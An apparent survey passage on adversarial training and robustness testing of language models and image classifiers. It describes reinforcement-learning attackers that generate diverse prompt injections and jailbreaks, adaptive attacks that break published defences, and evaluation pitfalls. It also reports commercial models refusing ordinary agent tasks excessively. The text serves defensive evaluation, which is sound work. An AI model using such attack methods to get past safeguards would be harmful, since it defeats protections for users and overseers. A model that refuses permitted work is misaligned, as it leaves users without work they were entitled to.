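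Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to solve the problem at OpenAI two years before *PIPETTE*, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a language model produce a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success, and then trained an attacker to achieve them. For each goal, the attacker wrote several attacks in a row and received a higher reward if each differed in style from the earlier ones.

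To measure style separately, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the goal and one for the style. Attacks at $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of $-0.28$, so they look very different. Without the goal coordinate, both are $(0,0.6)$ and their similarity is 1, because they use the same style for different goals.

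The table shows their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is the average distance between attacks. The curiosity reward is an earlier method that penalises similarity to previous attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
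| Separate goals, one attack each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Beutel and colleagues kept most of the attack success while greatly increasing the variety of styles, but a general moderation classifier judged success in this table. The attacker in the last row succeeded only 3% of the time on the goal-specific tests, so it had mostly ignored its assigned goals. Beutel and colleagues also found that the curiosity attacks looked much alike to a human reader despite their better scores. The experiments did not train a defender on the attacks, so they don't show how much the added variety would have helped.

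### A dictionary of strategies

*PIPETTE* measures coverage, the number of distinct ways of breaking the model that a collection contains, by working with descriptions of the attacks. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how the text diverts the agent. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The program then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations:

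$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}.$$

The columns of $X$ are the explanation vectors, the columns of $D$ are the strategies, and the entries of $\Gamma$ are the weights of each strategy in each explanation. The second term adds up the absolute values in $\Gamma$, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. The small language model that wrote the explanations then names and describes each strategy.

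To score a new attack, the program finds the strategies that best reproduce the attack's explanation and shows the top five to a grader model. The grader rates how completely these strategies explain the attack, and the rating becomes an Explainability Score (ES) from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a known trick should score near 1 and a new trick near 0. PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward of $1-\mathrm{ES}$, but only if the attack works, since meaningless text would also be hard to explain.

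The coverage reward still provides a training signal when every attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker writes six injections for one task and all six work, but only one uses a new strategy. A reward for success alone would be the same for all six, so it would not favor the new strategy. The coverage reward is 1 for the new injection and 0 for the other five. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the new injection gets 2.24 and each of the others gets $-0.45$, so the update makes the new strategy more likely.

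The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps because the attacker could otherwise find one strategy missing from it and keep repeating that strategy. It keeps the old records because the attacker could return to earlier strategies if the dictionary held only recent attacks. It adds new records only if their ES is below 0.5.

He and colleagues used the same score to check for mode collapse. They built dictionaries from larger and larger parts of each collection and measured how well these explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 with RL-Hammer's attacks and reached about 0.60 with PIPETTE's. For Llama, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77. With PISmith's attacks, the score stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 steps.

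Adding attacks to a collection can't reduce its coverage, so any fall in measured coverage must come from the measure. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks crowd rarer strategies out of the dictionary, and the early plateau fits their explanation. However, they have not compared the grader's scores with human judgements, and they trained their own attacker on those scores, so the size of PIPETTE's lead is uncertain.

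### Robustness and lost utility

PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama, more than either rival. It supplied 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and training on them gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. The other columns show the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed without an attack. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of these tasks and Llama completed 40.2%.

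| Model and training method | Worst ASR, PIPETTE's attacks | Tasks completed, RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks completed, PISmith's attacks | Tasks completed, PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 2.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 5.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

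Some of the improvement may come from how the tasks were scheduled, not only from the strategy reward. At each step, PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 tasks with six attempts each, while the other two attackers worked on four tasks with 16 or 32 attempts each. PIPETTE's attacker therefore trained on each task about three times as often during the run, which could make the collection more varied.

Fine-tuning gave a lower ASR than reinforcement learning in every setting, but it also reduced utility more. With RL-Hammer's and PISmith's attacks, Llama completed well under half as many tasks after fine-tuning as before. In reinforcement learning, the reward is 0 both when the agent obeys the injection and when it ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

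*PIPETTE* therefore trains the defender with its own method. Before each action, the model checks whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The program also scores every token the model writes by comparing the token's probability when the model is given a note to ignore the injection with its probability when the model is given a note to obey it. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama completed 41.2%. The gains over the undefended models were only three tasks and one task, respectively, so we can safely conclude only that utility did not fall.

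### Prompts that the training set never contained

An attacker can use many strategies and still start from too narrow a set of requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is why chat models trained to resist attacks still comply when someone only translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss around each prompt in the training set, but robustness after release depends on the average loss over all the prompts that people might write.

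Suppose 70% of harmful requests use a phrasing from the training set and 30% use others. If the worst-case loss is 0.1 on the familiar phrasing and 2 on the rest, the loss measured on the training set is 0.1, but the average over all harmful requests is 0.67. A stronger search around the familiar prompts can lower that average by at most 0.07. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown for images that robustness can need far more examples than ordinary accuracy.

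To get more prompts, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They give it a harmful response and have it write prompts that could have produced it. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts, try them on the model they want to defend, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. They then use continuous adversarial training (CAT) to attack the embeddings of these prompts. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

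The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 behaviours from a separate benchmark. "Random edits" uses 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words and changed capitals. "Any attack" also includes successes from sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
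| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding attacks | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen 2.5 14B, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded was 93% after training with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Training Llama only on varied prompts left it vulnerable to random edits, and training it only on embedding attacks left it vulnerable to new prompts, so it needed both.

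Nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from the diffusion prompts, the kind of attack it was trained on. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as CAT. The test used different behaviours from those in training, so the model had learned more than a list of prompts. However, the test suite did not include the translations and past-tense requests that motivated the work.

Two further experiments show that both the number of prompts and their effectiveness matter. Training on 16 effective prompts per behaviour instead of 1 raised the share of diffusion attacks that the model resisted from 46% to 78%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the model resisted only 39%. This was less than with a single effective prompt, so variety is of little use if the attacks don't work.

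They also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from the average on real prompts by at most $2M\tau$. Here $M$ bounds the size of the loss, and $\tau$ measures how much the two prompt distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference can never exceed $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\tau$ is small, and nobody has measured it. The theorem also doesn't cover the change in distribution caused by keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts.

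DAT made the models comply with fewer harmless requests that look unsafe. On XSTest, a set of such requests, Llama's compliance fell from 66% to 46%, the same as with CAT. Qwen's fell from 75% to 46%, compared with 54% with CAT. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by less than two points.

### Checks before training

The number of attacks in a collection is a poor measure of variety until someone has removed the copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking vendors who cite thousands of successful attacks whether they have removed copies. A practical start is to ignore capital letters, replace names and account numbers with placeholders, and merge attacks that are then nearly identical. Tava counts two attacks on the same goal as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.95.

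Next, a language model labels the strategy behind each remaining attack, and a person checks a random sample. If strategy $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the attacks, the effective number of strategies is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$. Ten equally common strategies give 10. If one of the ten accounts for 90% of the attacks and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is 1.7. Reading the sample also helps find attacks that fooled the judge without breaking the model.

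ADR is a useful warning sign while the attacker is still training, if the goals and sampling settings stay the same. It should be tracked over many updates because Tava observed that it can rise early on. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker can raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text, so only attacks of similar length should be compared. A stable ADR does not rule out mode collapse, because wording also affects the embeddings.

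Checking how many attack strategies the collection covers requires comparing it with attacks from another source, such as human testers or a different search method. Comparing two random halves of the collection would not work, because rewordings of the same attack would appear in both. If the share of outside attacks whose strategy is already in the collection stops rising as the collection grows, more attacks from the same attacker are unlikely to improve coverage.

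The most direct check is a pilot run in which developers train copies of a small model on equally large samples from two collections, then attack both copies with a method that contributed to neither collection. Forty tasks per copy would be too few, because detecting a difference as large as 47.5% versus 27.5% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 90 independent tasks per copy.

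## Testing whether the trained model is robust

A robustness test repeats the inner maximisation on a trained model. The weights stay fixed, and an attack searches for the worst allowed alteration of each input in a set the model has not trained on. If the attack searches badly, a model can look robust when it isn't. For example, an attack that returned every input unchanged would give a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy.

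Published tests have often been too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven owed their results to gradient masking, and better attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and the attacks did not disprove its published claims.

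The usual causes of masking have known remedies. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD cannot use it to change the image. The tester can keep the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence alters the image at random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

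### What each part of AutoAttack catches

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new defence. Its four parts fail on different networks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the allowed range, and halves when progress stalls. This catches networks that looked robust because the tester chose a bad step size.
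- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of nine wrong classes. It catches networks whose cross-entropy gradient has vanished.
- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, and the test then checks whether it is within the limit. It often works despite gradient masking.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

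DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. With $s_c$ for the score of the correct class, $s_w$ for that of the leading wrong class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores overall, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_w-s_c}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}.$$

For scores of $(10,8,2)$ with the first class correct, the DLR is $-2/8=-0.25$. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes neither the DLR nor the network's answers, but it shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the top score from about 0.12 to about $e^{-200}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so PGD on the cross-entropy has no direction in which to step.

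The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five networks, each labelled by the first author of the paper that proposed it. The last column gives the robust accuracy reported in that paper.

| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
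| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and the gradient-free attack is weaker. This is the pattern to expect from a network that is really robust. On Pang's network, testing with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, but APGD-DLR made the network misclassify every photograph.

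Robust accuracy against several attacks combined can be lower than against any one of them, because the attacks can succeed on different photographs. If one attack fools a network on 30% of photographs and another fools it on a different 30%, robust accuracy is 70% against each attack alone but 40% against both.

AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 networks, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the one exception, its result was within 0.03 points of a test that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and an attack designed for a particular defence can lower the accuracy further. RobustBench therefore lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to AutoAttack's figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

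### Warning signs of a false result

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack works properly. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for its own network, which makes it a useful example:

| Warning sign | Why it points to a weak attack | Robust accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | Extra steps should only improve the search | 76.31% with 1 step, 43.65% with 20 |
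| Attacks without access to the weights beat attacks with access | An attacker can always ignore the weights | 59.17% without access, 43.65% with access |
| Random changes succeed where gradients fail | A gradient search should beat guessing | No successes in 100 random changes per photograph |
| A larger $\varepsilon$ does not help the attacker | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels |
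| Accuracy stays above zero without a limit | The attacker can replace the whole picture | 0% |

The network passes, though the third check is thin. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 random changes, a thousand times as many.

A defence that shows a mild warning sign can still be useful. Mądry's MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 90.6% under both of AutoAttack's PGD variants and 88.6% under Square Attack. Some masking is probably present, but it raises the accuracy measured with PGD by only about two points.

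A model can pass all five checks and still be less robust than it appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes every check. Attacks that average the gradient over the noise still break it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports another cause of overestimated robustness, in which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. On one such network, PGD succeeded 40% of the time, one-step attacks 27%, transferred attacks 10% and random changes never. These rates were in the expected order, but the network was less robust than the PGD result suggested.

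*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to such tests, also recommends checking that an attack has converged by doubling its number of steps, which should not raise the success rate. It warns against following its own checklist mechanically, since a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

### What certification adds and costs

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one exists. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within the limit changes the label.

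In the Lipschitz networks that Prach and Lampert used, for example, moving the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ moves the list of class scores by at most $r$. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, which happens when one falls by $r/\sqrt2$ and the other rises by the same amount. If the correct class leads by 0.2, no alteration shorter than $0.2/\sqrt2$, or about 0.14, can change the answer. The calculation takes one pass through the network and no search.

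A network's robust accuracy is at most what an attack measures and at least what a certificate guarantees. For one MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the original paper reported 96.38% under its own attacks. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and a certificate guaranteed 93.32%. No attack could therefore lower AutoAttack's result by more than 0.64 points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reported in 2019 that most certification methods worked only on networks designed to be certified, and that the best uncertified defences often had far higher estimated robustness. Exact verification was often infeasible even for networks of modest size, as one would expect from Marro and Lombardi's hardness results. A certificate also covers only the inputs and perturbation set it was computed for. Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set for chatbots, so it is unclear what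 a certificate for one should cover.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

A static test of a language model replays a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. An adaptive test uses knowledge of how the model's defence works to search for attacks against it. Static tests need few resources and are repeatable, but a model can pass one by learning to recognise the kind of text on the list.

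*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on existing attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
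| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | 2 | 95% for one, and every trial for the other |

The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, one of the trained models, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with attacks found by search. Against one of the defences with a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it ignored how the defence worked and 95% when it used full knowledge of the method. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

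The three trained defences were trained on attacks that were weak or fixed in advance, so their failure doesn't show whether training that searches for new attacks at every step would also fail. Chen and colleagues later ran the same kind of search against *SecPO*, which does generate new attacks throughout training, and it succeeded far less often.

Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario. Their combined effort was large, so this doesn't show that one person would outperform the program. But it does mean that a model can have many undiscovered weaknesses even if an automated attack rarely succeeds against it.

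Other organisations need to test developers' own results. In 2026, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, measured a 20.8% attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-5.5 on DTaP-Bench, compared with 7.6% for their own 27B model. The benchmark's creators had reported 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All three models faced fixed injections but ran in different agent software, so the ranking is uncertain. The Berkeley team was also comparing a commercial model with its own defence. GPT-5.5 predates OpenAI's training on attacks from the finished GPT-Red.

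### How repeated attempts add up

ASR@k counts a case as lost if any of $k$ attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p=1\%$, at least one of 240 attempts succeeds 91% of the time. At $p=0.05\%$, the rate OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6, at least one of 800 attempts would succeed 33% of the time. A success rate per attempt therefore can't be compared with an ASR@800.

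Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula's. It is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed on one task in ten, and none succeed on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but ASR@240 is 10% instead of the formula's 91%. Repeating one trick in new words also lowers the figure, because if the first version fails, the others probably will too. So does a system that blocks a sender after several suspicious messages.

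Attackers who learn from failed attempts are more likely to succeed eventually. If each of the first 400 attempts has a 0.05% chance of success and each of the next 400 has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of the 800 succeeds (ASR@800) is 89%. Attackers can learn this way only if they see how the system responds, and someone who plants text on a web page may not see that.

In Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo test, a few tasks were apparently much easier to attack than the rest. Their attack broke the trained 27B model on 7 of 80 tasks within 800 tries. If all tasks were equally hard and the tries were independent, the successes would be spread almost evenly over the 800 tries, with a median near 400. The actual median was 96 queries to the model, so doubling the number of tries might have added few successes.

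Training raised the average number of queries for a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages leave out the 73 tasks on which the attack never worked, so they understate how much effort the model withstood.

The number of test cases also limits precision. With 7 successes in 80 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 17%, which includes the same attack's 11.3% success rate against GPT-5.5.

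### What to hold out from training

Training lowers the success rate of the attacks it uses, so testing with the training attacker makes the model look most robust. Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 model, for example, withstood GCG, its training attack, far better than it withstood TAP. Running the training attacker again doesn't solve this, because it will tend to miss the same weaknesses as before.

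Developers should decide what to hold out of training based on the claim they want to make about the model's robustness. Testing on new tasks with familiar attacks can show only that the model did not memorise its training tasks. To claim that the model resists unknown attackers, developers need to test it against attack methods not used in training, and claims about new uses require tests in whole domains that were left out.

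To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. The stronger half of the attacks is a harder test than a random half, but GPT-Red also supplied the training data, so this half mostly tests the model against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to generate.

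They also replayed injections that people had written for a competition in 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; one attack was recorded as a success, but a person found that this was a grading error. The attacks came from a source that was not used in training, but the test is static because the participants could not adapt their attacks to a model that did not yet exist.

Chen and colleagues trained the *SecPO* model only on text but also tested it on images. An adaptive attack that writes instructions into pictures succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the goal, but never against *SecPO*, even with 1,600 tries per case. Protection can evidently extend to types of input that were not in the training data.

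A low average attack success rate (ASR) on a held-out set can hide a higher rate on some types of task. The *SecPO* model's ASR was 7.6% overall, but 12.3% on 481 DTaP-Bench tasks where the injected instruction resembled the user's own task.

### Usefulness, refusals and judge errors

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Evaluators should therefore report robustness together with clean accuracy or utility, measured on the same version of the model and compared with its value before adversarial training. They should also count needless refusals separately, because a general knowledge test may not trigger any.

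Chen and colleagues found such refusals in commercial models. They ran AgentDyn, a set of 60 agent tasks, without attacks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, while the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, completed 71.7%. Based on the transcripts, they attribute much of Opus 5's low score to excessive refusals.

How much utility is worth giving up depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose one agent has an ASR of 2% and completes 60% of its tasks, while another has an ASR of 5% and completes 85%. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that someone attacks and $D$ the harm of a successful attack relative to the harm of a failed task. The first agent is better only if $0.03\,qD>0.25$. If someone attacks one task in a thousand, a successful attack has to be more than 8,000 times as bad as a failed task for the first agent to be better, which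 may well be true for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

For agents, the share of attacked tasks that the model still completes is also informative. A model that stops work whenever it notices an injection has a low ASR, but anyone who can plant text can stop it from working.

Judge errors distort the ASR most when a model is robust. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true ASR is $r$, the measured one is $0.9r+0.05(1-r)$. A true rate of 50% is measured as 47.5%, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and almost three quarters of those recorded successes are false. A fivefold reduction in the true rate, from 10% to 2%, would therefore look like a twofold one, from 13.5% to 6.7%. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out false successes.

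### A checklist for claims of adversarial training

A claim that adversarial training made a model robust deserves more trust if the developer can answer yes to these questions:

- Does the claim specify what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the defence, and how many attempts count as one case?
- Did at least one test search for new attacks against the finished model, using a method that training did not use?
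- For an image classifier, do the results include AutoAttack and show accuracy falling to zero as $\varepsilon$ grows?
- For a language model or agent, did people attack it as well as programs, and did the test include domains left out of training?
- Do compared models face the same number of attempts, on enough cases to tell them apart?
- Do the results include ordinary performance and needless refusals, before and after training?
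- Did a person check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including the attacks it marked as failures?
- Has anyone outside the developer's organisation been able to attack the model and publish the result?
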